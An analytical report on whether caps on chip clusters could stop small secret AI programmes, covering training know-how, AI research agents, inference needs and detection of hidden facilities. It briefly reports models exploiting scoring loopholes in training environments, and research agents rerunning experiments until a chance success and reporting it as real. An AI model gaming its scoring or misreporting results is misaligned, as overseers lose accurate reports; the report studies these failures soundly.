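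Preparing the training data takes more judgement. A programme can download filtered text for pre-training, but it still has to decide how much code, mathematics and science to mix in, and check that its test questions are not in the training text.

Reinforcement-learning environments are even harder to build. An environment is a set of tasks with the tools a model needs to attempt them and a program that scores the result. If the scoring program has a loophole, training will often teach the model to exploit it instead of doing the task. The tasks also can't be too easy or too hard. Little of this know-how is published. For its January 2026 guide to these environments, Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at the companies involved.

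Evaluation may be the hardest part for a secret team. Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so the team has to devise tests of the capability the programme wants. In biology, this requires specialists and eventually laboratory work.

### Staff and experiments at efficient laboratories

The companies that do the most with little computing power are small by industry standards but still have sizeable staffs. MiniMax listed 385 employees when it prepared to sell shares in late 2025, and Zhipu listed 883, about three-quarters of them in research and development. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 in early 2025. These companies also run products for millions of users, so a programme that needed only one model could manage with fewer people.

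MiniMax and Zhipu have far less computing power than their rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two companies combined. Even so, both use more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs.

The minimum cluster sizes in earlier sections cover only the final run. A programme that used as much compute on experiments as on the final run would need twice the chips or twice the time, so 16 H100s would take four years instead of two to produce a working model trained with 10^24 FLOP. A team with a good published recipe and a modest goal could need less experimentation. A team that makes poor choices could need much more compute, as Mertens and colleagues found 61-fold differences in efficiency between developers. If a team needs ten times the compute of an efficient one, it would need 6,200 H100-equivalents for the biology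 hazard, instead of the 620 estimated at 3x software progress. Know-how and chips can partly substitute for each other, so a cap on chips constrains an unskilled team much more than a skilled one.

Companies treat their unpublished methods as valuable. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what the staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Commercial caution would explain some of the redactions, but they suggest that public papers omit a good deal that would help other developers.

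### Lessons from weapons programmes

Scholars of weapons proliferation have argued for decades that this kind of gap slows the spread of weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers, and concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to design. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in a qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the craft.

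An article in The Independent described how physicists on the wartime American bomb project first thought that the difficulty lay in producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

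In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, by contrast, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. They did not have to make the nuclear material or build anything, so the experiment is strong evidence that outsiders can work out how to design a weapon but weak evidence that they could produce one.

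Biological programmes depended even more on tacit knowledge. Drawing on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that staff at a new site often could not reproduce a technique from written procedures unless experienced people moved there too. Secrecy made this worse because it kept apart specialists who could have solved each other's problems. Organisation and management could matter as much as materials or equipment.

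Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose biological attacks failed, is the usual example of a non-state weapons program. A 2011 study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, found that the sect's hierarchy made weapons projects easy to start and fund but distorted how members developed and judged them. A few loyal people did most of the technical work. A secret AI team could have the same weakness, since it would have no outsiders to point out bad ideas.

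### How much of this applies to software

The first difference between AI and nuclear weapons programmes is that AI work can be copied exactly. A copied training program is identical to the original and will run the same way on similar chips, whereas a less skilled machinist working from the same drawings may make a worse bomb component. Finished models can be copied too, and a clandestine project could download DeepSeek-V3, which has no equivalent for a nuclear programme.

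Practice also costs much less in AI than in nuclear weapons design. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is strongest where designers cannot test their work, and full nuclear tests are expensive and hard to hide. An AI team can start a small training run in the morning, see by evening whether a change helped, and repeat this hundreds of times without outsiders noticing. People with ordinary programming skills can acquire a lot of tacit knowledge this way in a year.

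An AI cluster also needs less physical infrastructure than a nuclear weapons program. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs for a nuclear weapon, including processing plants, materials specialists, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A cluster of 16 chips requires hardly any of this, although a cluster of several thousand chips requires some of the same construction and management.

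Judging results is difficult in AI training, as it is in weapons programs. A program may run without errors and still train a poor model, and inspecting the files will not reveal why. Secrecy would also hinder a clandestine AI project, as Ouagrham-Gormley argues it does weapons programs, because AI researchers learn a great deal from colleagues at other companies. Even so, tacit knowledge seems a much weaker barrier to training a model than to building a weapon. The comparison between the two fits worst here, so the weapons literature is a poor reason for a loose cap on chips.

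Ten years after an agreement halted large training runs, few people would have recent experience of running 50,000 chips together. Such "uninvention" is an attractive prospect, but a small clandestine programme does not need that skill, and the code, papers and open-weight models would still exist. Engineers can also learn from the models much of what they once learned only from each other.

### How quickly developers copy one another

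Economists call it a spillover when knowledge that one firm paid for benefits another. In AI, spillovers happen when researchers gossip, change employers or reconstruct a method from public hints. Epoch AI also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which others learn of a breakthrough and conclude that the goal is reachable and worth the effort.

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several companies produced their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. According to word of mouth cited in an Epoch AI article, Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

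AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better parallel for a small programme. A small academic team came close to matching it within seven months, before DeepMind had published the exact architecture or training methods. The team knew only some high-level features of the design. Its system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the team used 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's total. The computation took four weeks on 64 chips of a 2017 design, and 16 H100s could do it in about a day.

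Both examples involve people who were already among the best in their fields. The developers that matched o1 had large language models and staff to improve them, and RoseTTAFold came from a laboratory that had worked on protein structure for decades. Seven months is how long experts need once they know that something is possible. A state or a company might do about as well, but a group without such people would probably take longer and might never succeed.

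Epoch AI doubts that knowledge spillovers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing, partly because the leaders learn from the followers too. That limit matters to a company that wants to overtake its rivals, but a clandestine programme can accept being a year behind if the capability it copies was already dangerous a year ago.

### AI agents as engineers

A group without experts might now use AI agents instead. According to METR's latest measurements, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, if a computer can check the answer. This task length doubles about every 3.6 months. Clark (2026) describes a longer programming task, estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks, that Claude Opus 4.7 finished in 14 hours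 for $251.

Agents do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A secret team would need more help with evaluation than with any other part of its work.

OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By November, its agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the work that kept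 Meta's engineers on call while OPT-175B was training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* For each of two unpublished papers, they gave the research questions to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and a separate budget for chips. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix one fault in the software that ran the agents, but the agents handled the engineering of the research themselves. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

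The research itself was poor. The original authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. However, they had spent months on the same questions and could explain in detail what was wrong.

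*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3x to 3x, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic's agents work for experts who can choose good projects and discard bad results, so the acceleration there is weak evidence of what agents could do for a team without experts.

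Agents also require money and computing power. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up agent bills of $23,000 a day, enough to buy 16 H100s in less than three weeks. A secret team that used a closed model would expose its project to the model's provider. If it ran an open-weight model instead, it would have to use a slightly older model and divert chips from training.

### Repeating known methods and inventing new ones

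*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether agents can invent methods and not only repeat them. Owen and Bye asked two models to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments, about what a 16-chip cluster supplies in eight days.

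GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% before the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training. The model seems to have reused older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then reported the results as successes. An expert can catch this, but a team that relied on agents because it had no experts might believe the report and build on it, much as Aum's leaders misjudged their own projects.

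Newer models that already knew the human method did better, but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial version apparently remembered from its training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Even supplying the text of the paper did not close the gap. Agents therefore still struggle to carry out a known idea when it is recent and its details matter.

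Older and better documented methods are easier. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's July announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI left this out of its 81-page account of the model, so the size of the contribution is hard to judge, but the work is close to what a clandestine programme would want done. Fine-tuning an open-weight model or distilling from one is also well documented, and agents probably already make up for much of the missing engineering skill there. A team pre-training a large model from scratch would still want at least a few people who have done it before.

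If the length of checkable tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will be able to complete 160-hour tasks, equal to a month of skilled work, in about nine months. Open-weight models would follow some months later. By 2028, a lack of engineers may no longer do much to prevent a small group from repeating a published training method, although the group would still have to judge whether the resulting model was any good.

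## Limits on using a hazardous model with few chips

A programme that trains, copies or downloads a hazardous model still needs chips to run it. The number depends on the use. Answering one person's questions takes very few, while running thousands of agents takes a data centre. A cap on facility size can therefore limit how much a programme does with a model, even if the cap failed to prevent the programme from obtaining it.

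### Memory and computation

Running a model at a useful speed makes two demands on a cluster. The chips have to hold all the parameters in fast memory, and they have to do some arithmetic for each token:

inference compute per token (FLOP) ≈ 2 × active parameters

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token. This is a third of what training takes per token.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, for the largest open-weight model of July 2026. Each token therefore takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. At peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s could in theory process 150,000 tokens a second, so arithmetic speed would not prevent a small cluster from running the model.

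Memory is a tighter limit. According to the model card, Moonshot released K3's parameters at 4 bits (half a byte) each, in a format called MXFP4. At that size, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. The files are larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), partly because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of numbers. The largest cluster of H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared has 16 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 1.28 terabytes in total. K3 is therefore about a fifth too big for it, before counting the working memory that each conversation needs.

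This margin is thin. Six GB300s have 1.73 terabytes of memory but count as only about 15 H100-equivalents, so they would hold K3 and stay under the same limit. A cap would have to restrict memory as well as speed to close that gap. K3 can also be compressed to fit in less memory. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a third-party version on Hugging Face, uses about 2.5 bits per parameter, or roughly 0.9 terabytes in total. Rounding this coarsely usually makes a model less capable, but it is unclear how much ability K3 loses.

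Running a model well takes more than having a copy of it. Noqta reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving Kimi K3 to customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests chips on recorded coding sessions, and its *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* shows that older chips perform far worse. When each user received 107 tokens a second, a GB300 handled 11,814 tokens a second and an H200 handled only 70.

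Part of that 169-fold gap comes from software. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* notes that nobody has tuned the low-level code for the H100's generation, because the companies that do this work have moved on to newer chips. A clandestine team with old chips would have to write that code itself. This may not delay the team for long, since Kimi's launch post says an early version of K3 did most of the Kimi team's work on this kind of code.

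### How many agents a cluster can run

A cluster can keep one set of model parameters in memory and work on many conversations at once, each with its own working memory. Adding a tenth agent therefore takes much less additional memory than starting the first. People often call these agents "copies" of the model, which is slightly misleading because they share the same parameters.

Kimi K2.6 is a reasonable example of a mid-sized model. It has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to All Things How's *Kimi K2.6*. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* gives 3,449 tokens a second for each B200, a Blackwell chip, when every user receives 50 tokens a second. The test used 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, and the figure appears to count both. If so, each chip generates about 380 output tokens a second, enough for seven or eight agents at 50 tokens a second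 each. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so one H100-equivalent could run about three agents.

| H100-equivalents | Agents at once, at 50 tokens a second | Tokens written per day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 50 | 200 million |
| 100 | about 300 | 1.3 billion |
| 1,000 | about 3,000 | 13 billion |

Fifty tokens a second is over 2,000 words a minute, so each agent writes far faster than a person.

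At 3,449 tokens a second, the B200 was using only about 5% of its peak 8-bit speed. It spent most of the remaining time moving parameters and earlier text in and out of memory, which is why H100-equivalents predict training times much better than they predict the figures in this table.

A second benchmark is in line with the table, though its agents are slower and its model is larger. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes replaying real coding sessions of up to 200 turns on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and counting how many agents a system can sustain per megawatt of chip power. At 20 tokens a second per agent, Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for racks of 72 GB300s, roughly 20 times the figure for the H200. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so it supports at most about three agents.

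The same calculation for a GB300, which draws up to 1,400 watts, gives as many as 128 agents per chip. Five racks, or about 900 H100-equivalents, might run 46,000 agents, about fifteen times what the table implies. Nvidia tuned the software for the GB300 result, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s itself, so the gap between the chips is probably smaller. The GB300 result also depends on linking 72 chips closely, and a site capped at 16 or 100 H100-equivalents could not hold a rack of that size.

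The number of agents a small cluster can run will rise. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of that decline came from competition and cheaper hardware, which would not help a hidden cluster whose chips stay the same. But if better software alone cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the 16 chips that support 50 agents now would support 450 equally capable agents in two years.

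### Advice and the gaming card

A scientist who wants technical help from a model needs only one agent, running for part of the day. Inference compute therefore hardly limits this hazard, and a single gaming GPU may be enough.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 53 on a broad index of abilities, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Developers tune small models more heavily for popular benchmarks, so Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use could be somewhat longer.

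The later figure of a four-month lag, for 2026, covers open-weight models of any size, so it does not apply to a gaming card. The best open models no longer fit on such hardware. K3's files would fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090s. The lag for a single card is surely longer than four months and may have grown since 2025.

If the lag between the leading models and those that can run on one gaming graphics card were still 12 months, one card could now match the leading models of December 2025. Those models were much more capable than Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger Anthropic's stronger safeguards. The comparison probably overstates the danger in biology, because small models recall fewer facts. Such capability on a single card would still be a problem for a cap on cluster size, since no agreement is going to inspect individual gaming computers.

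### Hacking campaigns

Hacking takes more inference because agents fail often and have to try again. Kimi K3, for example, failed in nine of its ten attempts on a simulated network. GLM-5.3's browser attack used $1,000 of computing. At $2 an hour for a rented H100, the typical price in Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's spending, that buys 500 chip-hours, which 16 chips can supply in about 31 hours.

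Sixteen chips could thus support perhaps 50 intrusions at a time, enough to seriously harm a few chosen targets, while a thousand chips could support thousands. For intrusions, then, a cap on chips does reduce the danger, roughly in proportion to the number of chips it removes.

However, the scale of an attack that spreads by itself is not proportional to the number of chips the attacker has. The WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in 2017 without any AI. Once an AI agent has found a flaw in widely used software, an ordinary program can exploit it wherever it exists, and the attacker no longer needs the chips.

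### Automated research and its experiments

Automating AI research takes the most computing by far, because the agents need chips to run on and more chips for experiments. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents that ran 3,000 agents would have no chips left for experiments.

AI companies' budgets give some idea of how much computing power it takes to run experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the training runs that produced their released models.

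| Company | Computing for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar they spent on final training, MiniMax spent more than three dollars and OpenAI more than nine on experiments, synthetic data, models that were never released and other research.

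The shares are rough. They measure money, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the split in FLOP is more even. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. They had expected followers to need fewer experiments than a leader because followers can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Zhipu does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

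These shares give a rough upper limit on the extra computing a programme would need to copy a known model. The central estimate for the biology hazard, at 3x software progress, is a final run using 620 H100-equivalents for a year. In total, a programme that split its computing between the final run and other work as MiniMax did would need about 2,700, and one that split it as OpenAI did would need about 6,500. A programme doing original research would have less opportunity to reduce the extra computing.

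Running the agents also takes many chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. The heaviest users each use $23,000 worth a day, which would rent 480 H100s. List prices include a profit, so the agents actually run on fewer chips than that. OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but a clandestine site with 1,000 chips could probably support only a handful of people working this way.

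A facility cap therefore restrains automated research better than it restrains other hazards. A small site could still use agents to look for better algorithms, and it could test those that work at small scale, but it could not match the pace of a large company.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Small programmes gain from progress, but so do the large actors who might defend against them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out this argument in a simple model. A developer's money buys computing, and computing buys performance:

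performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h turns dollars into operations and depends on hardware, and f_a turns operations into performance and depends on algorithms. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance takes less money each year, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance each year, which benefits those who spend most.

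If a dangerous capability appears above some level of performance, the largest developers reach that level first, followed by mid-sized companies and eventually individuals. By the time individuals reach it, the largest developers are far ahead. Pilz and colleagues conclude that society gets a warning period between the discovery of a capability and its spread, during which the leading developers can test for it, tell governments and use their better models for defence. The lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling beyond which improvement no longer matters, but large actors can still run many more instances of their models.

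Events since 2023 fit the first half of the argument well. The models that alarmed their developers came from the largest companies, and Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to defenders in April 2026, some months before GLM-5.3, a model with part of its hacking ability, became free to download. Two Epoch AI polls, in June and September, detected no rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. That is mildly reassuring, but GLM-5.3 had been public for a few weeks at most when the polls were taken, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

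The value of the warning period depends on what defenders can do with it. Developers can fix a browser flaw within days of learning about it, but hospitals and factories run old software that may take years to replace, so a six-month lead covers only part of the problem. The problem is worse in biology. Even with enormous funding, the first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and most people waited longer for a dose. Pilz and colleagues accept that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that a better model is no defence. They instead suggest controls on laboratory equipment and DNA orders, and possibly limits on the spread of the models themselves. If a model were impossible to control, defenders could not safely use a stronger one either.

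### When an agreement stops the leaders

An agreement that halts large training runs also halts most of the performance effect, but the access effect continues. Pilz and colleagues warn that during a long pause, a growing number of actors could build dangerous models. They think preventing this might require worldwide oversight of computing, and that full control "may remain an elusive goal".

Their model probably makes a pause look somewhat worse than it would be, because it treats algorithmic progress as automatic and available to everyone. Large companies find many better algorithms by running expensive experiments. They also supply the strong AI models that others distil, and the biggest releases of open weights come from developers with thousands of chips. An agreement that stopped all this would considerably slow the access effect, though small programmes could still do a lot with published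 methods and existing AI models.

Defenders would also keep the leading closed models that existed when the pause began, and could run them in monitored data centres with millions of chips. This would give them an overwhelming advantage over a clandestine cluster of 1,000 chips in finding and repairing software flaws, and that advantage could last for years. It would help much less against a biological weapon, because making and distributing medicines are the slow steps in the response.

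The more serious loss is early warning of new dangerous capabilities. Without a pause, a large company with safety tests and a reputation to protect will usually be the first to encounter one. During a pause, nobody can lawfully train models beyond the limit, so the first to exceed it could be a secret programme, which would have no reason to tell anyone. Governments would at least know to prepare for hazards identified before the pause, and could do so while the cap kept small programmes from catching up.

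## The smallest undeclared facility that inspectors can find

If a secret programme may be the first to reach a new dangerous capability, governments need to find it before it finishes. Inspectors can look for its building and cooling equipment, its electricity use, the records of its chip purchases, or the people who work there. The outward signs of a building fade quickly as it gets smaller, but the traces left by purchases and staff depend on the number of chips and people, whatever the building looks like.

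Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring chips at known sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that as facilities shrink, finding hidden chips becomes impossible first, because the other two jobs start from chips that somebody already knows about. If tracking new chips works, inspectors only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

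### Buildings and cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors. This equipment is therefore the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how it changes with the size of the facility, assuming roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Detection if nobody is hiding the site |
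|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | cooling towers or large chiller plants | reliable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chiller plants | mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, as at hospitals and hotels | much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | no distinctive outward sign |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. Cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW, so a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would normally use the same kind of cooling equipment as supermarkets and offices. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

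All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. Even a site with 10,000 could perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, three times the amount assumed for the biology hazard with mid-2025 methods.

The figure of 10,000 for unhidden sites rests largely on a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). But four sites are very few, and a program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss all four about one time in 16. The sample also had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so recognition could begin to fail anywhere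 in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single open analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but does not rule it out below that, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also say that active concealment has not been studied enough.

The classifier's result could also be too optimistic, because recognising a data centre in a selected image is easier than finding one somewhere in a country. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. It recommends them mainly for following construction at known sites, and it concentrates on sites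 of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings.

Images can reveal a lot about large known sites. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, where the proposed permits covered 15. Epoch AI used the site's cooling equipment to estimate its capacity at 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. An estimate this rough can expose a false declaration by a very large site, but it cannot show that a site has 120 H100s instead of 100.

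Searchers also need a reason to look at a particular place. Epoch AI often starts from news reports, rumours and existing databases, then checks satellite images, permits and company statements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are too obscure to be found through any of the usual leads, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Epoch AI's catalogue covers about 15% of the world's AI computing, partly because Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites.

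The 10 MW limit is on heat, so more computing fits below it as chips become more efficient. If operations per watt keep rising by 40% a year, a 10 MW site built in two years will hold about twice as much computing as one built today. An agreement that kept new chips out of secret sites would stop this growth.

### Electricity and other physical signals

A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Inspectors with access to a utility's records could search for steady loads of the right size. A steady load of 10 MW is large enough for a utility to notice, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW.

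The number of candidate sites rises steeply as the load gets smaller. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Those figures cover only buildings recognised as data centres. A steady load of 0.1 MW is also normal for businesses with refrigeration or equipment that runs all night, and is enough to power about 100 H100s. The United States alone has millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared need about 20 kW, less than a typical fast charger for electric cars.

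Electricity records are most useful in combination with satellite images. A building that looks ordinary from above may use a surprising amount of power, and one that looks suspicious may use little. Inspectors can buy the images without anyone's permission, but they need a utility's cooperation to see its records, and a government that was running the secret site itself would be unlikely to help.

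Other physical signals are weaker still. Little of the data that passes between chips in a training cluster leaves the building, so monitoring internet traffic doesn't reveal much. Sensors for sound, vibration and electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

### Purchase records

Buying and shipping a chip creates invoices, customs forms and contracts before anyone switches it on, whatever building it ends up in. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million and were part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also used trade data to trace 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4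 million in total. The average shipment was worth around $270,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

Purchase records can reveal quantities of chips too small for satellites to detect. However, the 56 chips were discovered because public institutions had left records of buying them, and a secret military programme would leave fewer records. Records also usually identify the owner but not the location, and around a million H100-equivalents have no known owner.

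Governments can also track chips directly. Reuters reported that American authorities had placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, according to Crouse (2025) in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. A tracker works as well for one server as for a thousand, but investigators can place one only if they suspect the shipment before it leaves.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

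*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence. Three rely on technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and open-source information less robust, so they use them only as supplements.

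The technical layers could eventually reveal exactly what a known data centre is doing, but much of the technology does not yet exist in a tested form. These layers also do little to reveal chips in unknown locations. The layers that rely on people can reveal such chips, and they need less preparation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that human intelligence, including spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, could be ready in less than a year.

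None of these sources needs a building of any particular size. A technician can report 16 chips in a basement as easily as 10,000 in a warehouse. But a smaller programme employs fewer people who might talk. If each person in the secret has the same independent chance q of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The table uses two invented values of q, because nobody has measured the real one.

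| People who know | Chance of a report within a year if q = 0.5% | If q = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% |
| 500 | 92% | over 99% |

Whistleblowing therefore threatens a state programme of fifty to a hundred people considerably more than a group of five to twenty, unless the state can make its staff much more loyal or more afraid. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The risk of exposure also grows with the length of the programme. Over the two years that 16 H100s need to perform 10^24 FLOP, ten people who each had a 2% yearly chance of reporting the project would have a 33% chance of exposing it.

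How much inspectors learn from interviews depends on how well people lie. Intelligence agencies can work without a suspected state's consent, but other governments may find their evidence hard to check. Baker and colleagues expect that states could become confident in verification if the technology matures. But their study covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so this expectation does not extend to a team with 100 chips.

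A programme might also spread its chips over many small linked sites. In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total in 16 H100s, to the definition of a cluster in its draft agreement. Owners would have to register any cluster above that limit, even if its computing speed is below the existing speed limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and require five times as many sites.

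Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee they would all keep quiet. The table supports this for a frontier-scale project, but it is much less reassuring about a team that needs only one or two sites for a more modest model.

### Challenge inspections

Once inspectors have a lead, they need the right to follow it. In a challenge inspection, one party to an agreement demands a visit to a site where it suspects a violation. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include such inspections and five protect whistleblowers. Inside a building, inspectors can recognise even a small cluster without relying on outward signs.

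Challenge inspections work badly without a lead. If inspectors could make 1,000 visits a year to randomly chosen sites, they could reach most of the world's data centres above 10 MW in one year, but any particular site among the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW would have only a 3% to 10% chance of a visit. A cluster in a building that nobody has identified as a data centre would have a far smaller chance.

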